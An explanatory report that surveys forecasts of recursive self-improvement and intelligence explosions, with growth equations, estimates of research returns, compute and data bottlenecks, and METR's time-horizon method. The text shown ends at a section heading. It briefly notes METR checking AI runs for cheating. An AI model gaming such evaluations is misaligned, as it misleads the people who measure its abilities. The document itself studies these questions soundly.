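# Forecasting recursive self-improvement: how experts have judged its timing and why the date is hard to predict

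## What is being forecast, and why one term covers several events

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The idea dates from the 1960s and was mostly theoretical for decades. AI companies now use their own models to do much of their research and development, and forecasters, economists and the companies have begun to publish predicted dates for the next steps.

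Those dates are far apart. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated about a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. At almost the same time, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported forecasts for a broader milestone. The median year was 2050 among the experts surveyed and 2047 among superforecasters, people whose scored forecasts have been unusually accurate.

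Clark is forecasting when a frontier model will be able to build its own successor, a change in one occupation at a handful of companies. The panel was forecasting when a commercial product would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Clark's date of 2028 and the panel's date of 2050 could both be right, because a system could design its successor at enormous expense and still do a solicitor's work badly.

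The definitions explain only part of the disagreement. If automated AI research led within a year or two to systems that beat professionals at everything else, the two dates would be close together. Anyone who accepts both forecasts must expect a gap of roughly two decades, and therefore doubt that automated research would set off a rapid, general intelligence explosion.

### How companies build a frontier model

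A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, begins as a large neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further, partly on tasks such as programming and mathematics where a computer can check the answer. The main training run can take three months or more, but most of the computing happens before it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs.

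Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides the human work into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up infrastructure and monitor training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret results and choose what to try next. According to Clark, very little of this work requires brilliant insight. People take a system that works, enlarge some part of it, see what breaks, fix that, and enlarge it again.

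Two quantities, compute and algorithmic efficiency, come up in nearly every forecast. Compute is the computing power that a company uses to train models, test research ideas and run finished systems, including any that do research. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Better software matters especially for the loop because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips require factories that take years to build.

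AI now does much of the engineering. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Research is less automated, and people's remaining role in it is mostly choosing the direction. In one Anthropic project on AI safety, Claude agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but humans picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

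### Good's argument

The reasoning behind most of these forecasts goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
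4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good also implicitly relies on repetition, in which one machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and so on.

Given Good's definition, it is hard to deny that such a machine could design better ones. Good also assumes that an explosion must follow, which is a separate claim. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, the next designs one 2.5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 22% better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues argue more generally that the explosion may not happen if new ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of something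 that more intelligence does not supply.

Whether self-improvement becomes an explosion also depends on how long each round of design, training and testing takes. If a round takes a year and each machine improves on the last by a steady 10%, the result is growth of 10% a year, which is too slow to call an explosion. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that forecasters have neglected it.

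Good also starts from a much higher point than Clark does, with a machine that already beats every human at every intellectual task. That is beyond even the panel's milestone. In the modern version of the argument, the loop could begin with a system that only does the job of today's AI researchers. This makes an early start more plausible, but it is less safe to assume that an explosion would follow, since a system that only matches good researchers might run into the same difficulties they do.

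### Five events

People use "recursive self-improvement" for at least five different events, some of which have happened.

"Recursive self-improvement" can refer to AI helping with AI research, which began years ago. There is plenty of evidence that researchers get better or faster results with AI tools. Ord's examples include AI that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022.

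Whether AI already does most of AI research depends on what one counts. AI began writing more than half of Anthropic's code some time ago, but it does a smaller share of the company's research and development as a whole. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI completed 26% of that work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The share is changing so fast that the August figure may be badly out of date by December.

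One of the events being forecast is AI doing all of AI research. The clearest test would be to send the researchers home and see whether the next model is just as good. No company is likely to try that, and staff numbers are a poor substitute. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "automatability", when AI could match human researchers' improvements at equal cost, from automation itself, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in jobs that AI could do. Neither had arrived by December 2026. Anthropic wrote in June, "We are not there yet", and in September Chan and colleagues noted that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Clark expects the first demonstration to be on a small model, because frontier models cost much more and so much skilled work goes into them.

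One event the term covers is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without added people or compute. This is hard to observe because both keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year in recent years, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so faster progress alone is little evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that three of four capability measures had sped up compared with a straight-line trend from 2023 onward, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That acceleration was real, but staff and chips were also multiplying at the time. Self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, based on the estimates available. Cunningham and colleagues,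 using a rough calculation, found the feedback loop too weak to sustain it. Chan and colleagues agree, but add that newer systems are likely getting close.

One event the term covers is a speed-up that fits years of AI progress into months. Chan and colleagues calculate that if progress ran ten times faster than today, a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. No speed-up that large has appeared in general AI capabilities. The length of software tasks that AI can complete used to double about every seven months and, by Anthropic's account, now doubles about every four, which is less than a twofold speed-up.

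### Full automation without an explosion

Suppose a company's AI systems have replaced all 1,000 of its researchers, while its stock of chips stays fixed. In the first year, the systems find improvements that halve the computing power needed to run them, so the same chips now support the equivalent of 2,000 researchers. The easy ideas are then gone, and each further halving takes three times as much work as the one before. The second halving takes 1.5 years with 2,000 researchers, and the third takes 2.25 years with 4,000. This company has passed the points at which AI helps with the research, does most of it and does all of it, and each generation of its systems is better than the last, but its progress is slowing down.

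The outcome depends on how much more work each halving takes than the one before. If each took only one and a half times as much, the second would take nine months and the third less than seven. Economists summarise this relationship in a number called the returns to research effort, or r, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.

The example is tilted toward slower progress in one respect, because it starts the AI workforce at the size of the human one. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. The leading companies employ thousands. A jump that large could bring a temporary burst of rapid progress even where r is below 1, provided the new researchers had enough compute left for their experiments.

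The events also don't have to come in the order above. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, objected that the report's argument did not account for substantial acceleration before full automation. Anthropic's June article describes such a case, in which people still choose research directions, AI does nearly everything else, and the gains compound. A forecaster who waits for full automation could therefore miss the start of recursive self-improvement.

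### Competing definitions

Researchers have no agreed vocabulary for these events. Cunningham and colleagues found the term "recursive self-improvement" used so inconsistently that they built their analysis around self-sustaining acceleration instead. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) gives another definition, under which recursive self-improvement begins only when AI makes the research process itself more efficient. Making training cheaper does not qualify, because that improves a product of research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and gave them set definitions when the terms first came up.

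| Source | Term | What has to happen | Has it, by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Recursive self-improvement | AI contributes to building better AI, even if humans do almost all the work or the gains fizzle out | Yes |
| Anthropic | Recursive self-improvement | AI designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to speed up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as labour and training compute | Probably not |
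| Field and colleagues | Intelligence explosion | AI builds better AI, faster and better each time, with exponential growth that eventually needs no humans | No |
| Chan and colleagues | Intelligence explosion | An AI-driven acceleration compresses years of advances into months or less | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | No |

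The definition Field and colleagues used combines full automation, self-sustaining growth and rising speed into one event, so an interviewee who doubted any of the three had reason to doubt the whole. The word "exponential" is also a problem, because something that doubles every year grows exponentially but never speeds up in percentage terms. In Cunningham and colleagues' scheme, exponential growth is the boundary between a loop that fizzles out and one that accelerates. For AI that automates research, Field and colleagues deliberately chose a loose test, that it can "meaningfully contribute" to frontier models. Today's systems pass that test but fail an earlier one, which Field and colleagues quote, that required AI to replace any remote research worker at a leading company.

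Chan and colleagues define an explosion by its speed. They note that self-sustaining acceleration is necessary for an explosion driven by software alone. It is not sufficient, because a loop that shortened the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency from twelve months to eleven would be accelerating, but hardly anyone outside the field would notice. Cunningham and colleagues define an explosion mathematically, as growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects this to happen in the real world, and he takes the infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting before then. He also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Such growth could pack years of progress into months, which would make it an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition but not by Cunningham and colleagues'.

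From here on, "recursive self-improvement" means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, in repeated rounds, whether or not people still take part. "Full automation" means that the research needs no humans. "Self-sustaining acceleration", as Cunningham and colleagues use it, means progress that keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and the stock of compute stay fixed. "Intelligence explosion", as Chan and colleagues use it, means years of progress in months or less. By these definitions, recursive self-improvement has already begun in a weak form, so a forecast of when it will "start" is unclear unless the forecaster says which event it refers to.

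## Growth models: whether the loop sustains itself and how fast it runs

Once AI systems do all the research on AI, each software improvement lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips but also makes the next improvement harder to find. Economists have modelled opposing effects like these since 1995, when Charles Jones published an equation for how a stock of ideas grows. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt his equation, in which whether progress accelerates depends on which of two numbers is larger. Researchers have only rough estimates of both, and the resulting dates differ by years.

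### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the equation as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software. When A doubles, a company needs half the compute to get the same result. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising at a given moment, and E is the amount of research labour, human or automated.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With a lower λ, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, the same group of researchers improves the software half as fast, in percentage terms, each time the software's quality doubles. With β = 0, their percentage rate of improvement stays the same.

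Other industries provide good evidence that β is above zero. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which Chan and colleagues cite, found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed far more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. AI research has also used up some easy gains that can be made only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

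While humans do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation ties E to the software itself:

E = kA

Here k is a constant that depends on how many chips the company has. The relation holds exactly if A measures how efficiently AI systems run, because software that needs half the compute lets the same chips support twice as many automated researchers. If A measures how efficiently AI systems are trained, raising it gives the company better automated researchers instead of more of them. The relation then holds only if doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling headcount, which Chan and colleagues call a potentially questionable assumption.

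Putting kA in place of E, and writing c for k^λ, gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, although the software still gets better. If the two are equal, progress continues at a steady percentage rate. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, so progress accelerates only when r is above 1. r is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. In the earlier example of a company that replaced its 1,000 researchers, r was about 0.6 when progress slowed down and about 1.7 when it sped up. Ord uses the letter r for 1+λ−β, which crosses 1 at the same point but otherwise takes different values.

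### From the equation to a date

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Their values for λ and β are averages across three areas of AI research, based on estimates in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. For the first, Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone need to double training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. Adding up the nine gives

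4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The calculation measures time from the day of full automation, so it forecasts how fast the loop would run but not when it would begin.

It also shows where the equation must break down. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks, and if growth kept following the equation, A would reach infinity around two months after the tenfold mark. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because software will reach computational and physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

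The larger problem is the uncertainty in r. Ho and Whitfill give 90% credible intervals, ranges that have a 90% probability of containing r under their method. The interval is 0.727 to 2.094 for computer vision, 1.069 to 3.212 for language models, and 0.380 to 2.708 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own attempts.

Suppose β stays at 1.01 and only λ changes. At the low end for computer vision, where r is 0.727, λ is about 0.73 and each doubling takes 21% longer than the one before. The same nine doublings take about eight years, and by the end the software is improving at less than a fifth of its original rate. At the high end, where r is 2.094, λ is about 2.11 and each doubling takes less than half as long as the last. Progress is ten times faster after three doublings, which take a little over seven and a half months.

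| r | Source of the value | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.380 | Reinforcement learning, low end | 54% longer | Never |
| 0.727 | Computer vision, low end | 21% longer | Never |
| 1.069 | Language models, low end | 5% shorter | About 7 years |
| 1.386 | Average of the three areas | 24% shorter | About 17 months |
| 2.094 | Computer vision, high end | 54% shorter | About 7.6 months |
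| 2.708 | Reinforcement learning, high end | 70% shorter | About 6 months |
| 3.212 | Language models, high end | 79% shorter | About 5 months |

A forecaster who knew the exact day of full automation would still not know whether progress would then slow down or become ten times faster within a year. For language models, the most relevant of the three areas, the interval lies entirely above 1, but the time to a tenfold speed-up still ranges from five months to seven years.

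Knowing r exactly would not determine the date either, because the speed of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, and Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate the two exponents separately, but hope the ratio is more reliable. If r stays at 1.39, the 17 months become 23 when λ is 1 and 44 when λ is 0.5.

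The calculation also starts from today's pace of progress, so it leaves out any immediate speedup from replacing a few thousand people with an automated workforce. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), assume an initial jump. In their model, software progress becomes 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of eight, as soon as a company deploys AI that can do the research.

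Such a jump could speed up progress for a while even when r is low. If r is 0.727, the pessimistic value, and progress starts at eight times today's pace (itself a guess), progress slows from the first day but takes about 19 months to fall back to today's pace. In that time the software doubles in quality almost eleven times, compared with about four times at today's pace. The company would get around four years of progress in 19 months, although by the usual test the loop would have failed to sustain itself.

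### Where the estimates of r come from

To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast software has improved and how fast the effort behind it has grown. Ho and Whitfill measure effort by counting published papers in each area. For software quality, they have only an average growth rate, so they must assume progress was steady.

They also estimate r without paper counts, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. The company's compute spending grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year and its staff by a factor of about 2.3. They give compute two-thirds of the weight, since it accounts for about that share of research spending, and compare the result with a threefold annual improvement in training efficiency. This gives an r of about 0.96. The central estimate from paper counts in language modelling is 1.89, so two reasonable methods put r on opposite sides of the threshold.

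Computer chess has better data, because ratings of chess programs go back many years. Tadepalli lists a central estimate for chess of 0.83, with a range of about 0.53 to 1.12, from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. A central estimate below 1 in the area with the best-documented progress weakens the case for an explosion, though chess programs may be a poor guide to frontier models.

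The historical estimates may be too high, mainly because compute was growing rapidly throughout the period. Some improvements attributed to better software may have worked only because models were getting larger. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when there is a lot of training compute but relatively small ones when there is little. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they outrun the available compute. Historical data would then show steady software progress as compute grew, but a company that automated its research without buying more chips would stall.

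Other considerations suggest that the loop is more likely to sustain itself. Most estimates cover only a model's initial training and leave out later improvements, such as further training and better tools. Much of the research that AI companies use comes from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Ho and Whitfill note that counting this work would lower the estimated growth in research effort and so raise the estimate of r. The usual equation also ignores the possibility that a more capable AI system is worth far more to research than extra copies of an older one.

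Some of the problems could bias r in either direction. A paper count may leave out neighbouring fields that contributed ideas or include unrelated work. Existing estimates use training efficiency, although the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently AI systems run. Economists designed the equation for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that, without a limit on parallel work, it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes.

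### A test of the loop as it is now

The analysis so far assumes full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the work. They follow an improvement around the loop and multiply three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

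One elasticity is the return to research, which is how much algorithmic efficiency improves for a given increase in research effort. They set it at 1 because efficiency, research staff and experimental compute have all roughly tripled each year.

Another links algorithmic efficiency to capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. AI models trained with about 2.7 times as much compute score about 6.5 points higher, and better algorithms are assumed to help as much as the equivalent extra compute. Capability is defined so that its elasticity with respect to algorithmic efficiency is 6.5.

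The remaining elasticity is the gain in research effort from one more index point. There is almost no direct evidence on it, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be for the product of the three elasticities to reach 1. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point, which is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would need to make research about 15% more productive.

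They compare this threshold with reports from Anthropic's staff. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

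With 9% instead of 15%, the product of the three elasticities is a little under 0.6. A 1% improvement in algorithms would then lead to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then one of about 0.35%, and so on until the effect faded. AI would add to progress but could not sustain the acceleration by itself.

The evidence for the 9% is weak, and most of the known faults make it too high. The fourfold gain comes from people's estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. It also describes gains on engineers' tasks, whereas research effort includes compute, which AI does not make more plentiful. The survey asked about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the fourfold gain and the 16 points come from different models. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the gain per point has probably been rising, which would make 9% too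 low for the present.

The threshold is no more certain. It depends on the figure of 1 for the return to research, which relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year, which covers every stage of development. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. But research effort has probably also grown faster, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders cannot tell which change has the larger effect without knowing how companies divide their spending.

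Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the missing elasticity, without surveys. Their method multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3, which reflects how much a gain in capability is worth compared with more copies of the same system. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers before the loop sustained itself. No company publishes that share, and the 0.15 to 0.3 range comes from a 2023 report.

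Testing one company at a time could also miss acceleration across the industry. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold from the mathematics of delayed feedback and extends it to companies that learn from each other. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.6 of a further improvement at the same company and 0.5 at its rival. Neither company can sustain an acceleration alone, but together they can, because the total of 1.1 is above 1.

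### Compute

The growth equation leaves out the compute researchers need to test ideas. If a company has ten times as many automated researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher has a tenth as much compute for experiments. The effect on progress depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate from companies' behaviour how readily labour can replace compute. If it can do so readily, the condition for an explosion is that λ is larger than β. If each is of little use without the other, progress accelerates only if β is below zero, which would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

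They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. When one input gets cheaper, a company that can easily substitute it for another buys a lot more of it, so the change in compute per employee shows how substitutable labour and compute are. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means labour and compute can largely substitute for each other.

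They then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. This version counts the near-frontier experiments a company can afford, and the price of each has risen faster than wages. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same 27 observations are therefore compatible with an explosion or rule one out, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with frontier models, which nobody has tested.

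The data would not support a firm conclusion in any case. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with a later estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development compute that year on experiments.

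Labour might also replace compute only up to a point. Ho and Whitfill consider a standard intermediate case in which more researchers always help, but each doubling helps less if compute stays the same. Since compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, the effective r is a third of the original. The central estimates of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models fall to about 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself, even with this fairly mild version of the bottleneck.

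Even a stronger bottleneck could allow a large speed-up before it took hold. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examined a formula in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. A company that got even a third of the way to that ceiling would be improving its software ten times as fast as before. A reader objected that the ratio of researchers to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple formula, but less persuasive if researchers need experiments close to the size of frontier models.

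There is some evidence that experiments have to keep pace with frontier models. In May 2025, Josephson reported in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are those that take the most compute to find and validate. However, companies already extrapolate from small experiments to large models, and AI researchers might learn to do it better. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds that algorithmic improvements have made experiments more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. But this helps only if experiments do not have to keep pace with frontier models, which also become more efficient to train.

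Compute can also grow, because better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson and colleagues model several such loops at once, including those through hardware research and the wider economy. They set out how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other input and combine the effects into a single number, which must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. Even if feedback through software alone is too weak, the combined feedback could be strong enough once a company can also buy more chips. That acceleration would be slower, however, because factories and data centres take time to build.

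### Data

Companies have trained language models mostly on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of this text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Demonstrations by human experts become less useful as AI systems overtake the experts. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly avoided these limits by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. AI research suits this method because an automated researcher can change a training program, run it and see whether the result is better. Biology may suit it less because experiments on living things are slow and noisy.

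A shortage of data could therefore make acceleration uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. If only the narrow ones improve quickly, a company's software progress could accelerate while its systems remained mediocre at work where success is hard to check.

How serious the shortage is depends on how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Some of that progress, such as filtering out poor training text, is probably a one-time gain. But Ho and Whitfill note that AI systems can check, filter and generate data and build training exercises. AI could therefore automate much of the work of improving data, even if most progress comes from it.

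### Tasks that resist automation

The standard growth equation treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Some tasks are beyond a weaker system however many copies a company runs. If people still have to do those tasks, their speed limits the pace of everything else, which economists call the Baumol effect.

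His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough. Progress is held back by the tasks that still need humans if only efficiency improves, and if only capability improves, the company spreads the same compute over more tasks without gaining any researchers. Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

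Tadepalli estimates an r of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, by comparing an efficiency improvement of about 2.5-fold a year with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold. Unlike most earlier estimates, this one relies mainly on the cost of running models, which determines how many automated researchers a company can have.

Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of everything AI researchers do. He uses the time horizon, which is the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, and the spread of task lengths in a set of 96 tasks compiled by METR. On his assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He attributes just under half of the growth in time horizons to software and gets an r for capability of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

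Hard-to-automate tasks would then be a smaller obstacle than slow gains in efficiency. This assumes that a task's length is a good guide to whether AI can do it, and that METR's tasks resemble the daily work of an AI company. If some short tasks are very hard for AI, such as judging which of two research directions is more promising, reliance on people could slow the loop for much longer than the model implies.

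Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of the runs, but he says this is not a probability because it depends on the ranges he chose. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from the rate of efficiency progress. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, and it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out the compute that companies need for experiments, so even its most favourable runs don't account for one of the main objections to self-sustaining acceleration.

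More capable systems may eventually overcome the remaining obstacles. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can set off explosive growth even while some tasks remain unautomated. But Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will take longest to automate, or on how much they will slow the rest.

### Long training runs and the delay between rounds

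The growth equation also assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, researchers often have to wait three months or more for a training run to finish before they know what to try next. In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling of software quality takes less than three months. If companies managed only one doubling per three-month run, progress would never exceed one and a half times its starting speed.

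Companies can avoid some of this waiting by continuing to improve an existing model after its main training run. More efficient training also shortens the time needed to reach a given level of capability, and a single run can combine several improvements that automated researchers found during the previous run. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much waiting these methods can avoid.

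Ord studies how the delay affects the shape of an explosion. In his model, capability can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He illustrates this with an old argument about computer chips. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, they then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continues, speed becomes infinite after four years. But if each round must take at least some minimum time, such as a month, only finitely many rounds fit in any period, so speed stays finite however large the gain from each round.

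He thinks such a lower limit is likely. Some loops are very short, such as an AI system rewriting the instructions and tools around it, but these improve only a small part of what makes it good at research. Developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while the rounds got shorter, become a fast but steady exponential once they reached that limit, and level off as the software approached its own limits.

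In a related result, Burtsev finds that once research is fast enough, the pace of improvement depends on how long an improvement takes to reach a new model. If each improvement leads to 1.5 times as much improvement in the next cycle, and a cycle takes six months, the effect can grow by at most 50% every six months, however many researchers the company adds. This could still be very fast by ordinary standards, but the company would have to shorten its development cycle to go faster.

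A loop can also accelerate for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of model development than at others, and they show how this could produce such a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each use half of a system's compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress on that process might accelerate dramatically, but even if it eventually needed no compute, the whole system would be only twice as efficient. Gains are also limited when a process is close to a natural limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can improve by a factor of two at most.

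During such a spurt, a company might correctly measure returns above 1 and still be only months away from a slowdown. Ord notes more generally that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth will keep accelerating, unless one already knows the form of the equation behind it. Returns below 1 are equally inconclusive, because a new method could raise them again.

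## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do: AI 2027 and its revisions

A growth model can estimate how fast AI would progress after full automation, but predicting when full automation will come requires a separate forecast. Many forecasters get that date by extending a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The AI Futures Project, a research organisation, did this for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading AI company in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence, far outperforming people at almost every intellectual task, by the end of that year. The group has since moved its forecasts several years later and then earlier again.

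### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The system is usually several times faster than the human when it succeeds, so the horizon is not the length of time it can work alone.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on most of the tasks. The geometric mean of their successful attempts becomes the task's length. METR then runs each AI system six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that relates length to success. In its simplest form the curve is

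odds of success = (H / t)^b

The odds are the ratio of successes to failures, t is the human time for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the odds are one to one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original estimates were 56 minutes at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%, which makes b about 1.05, so doubling the length of a task roughly halves the odds. The same curve would put 99% reliability at tasks of about 40 seconds, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.

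METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and a computer can usually score the result. The human participants also start without background knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

A single horizon also hides how uneven a model's abilities are. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks 90 minutes to three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

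### Why the trend looks faster since 2024

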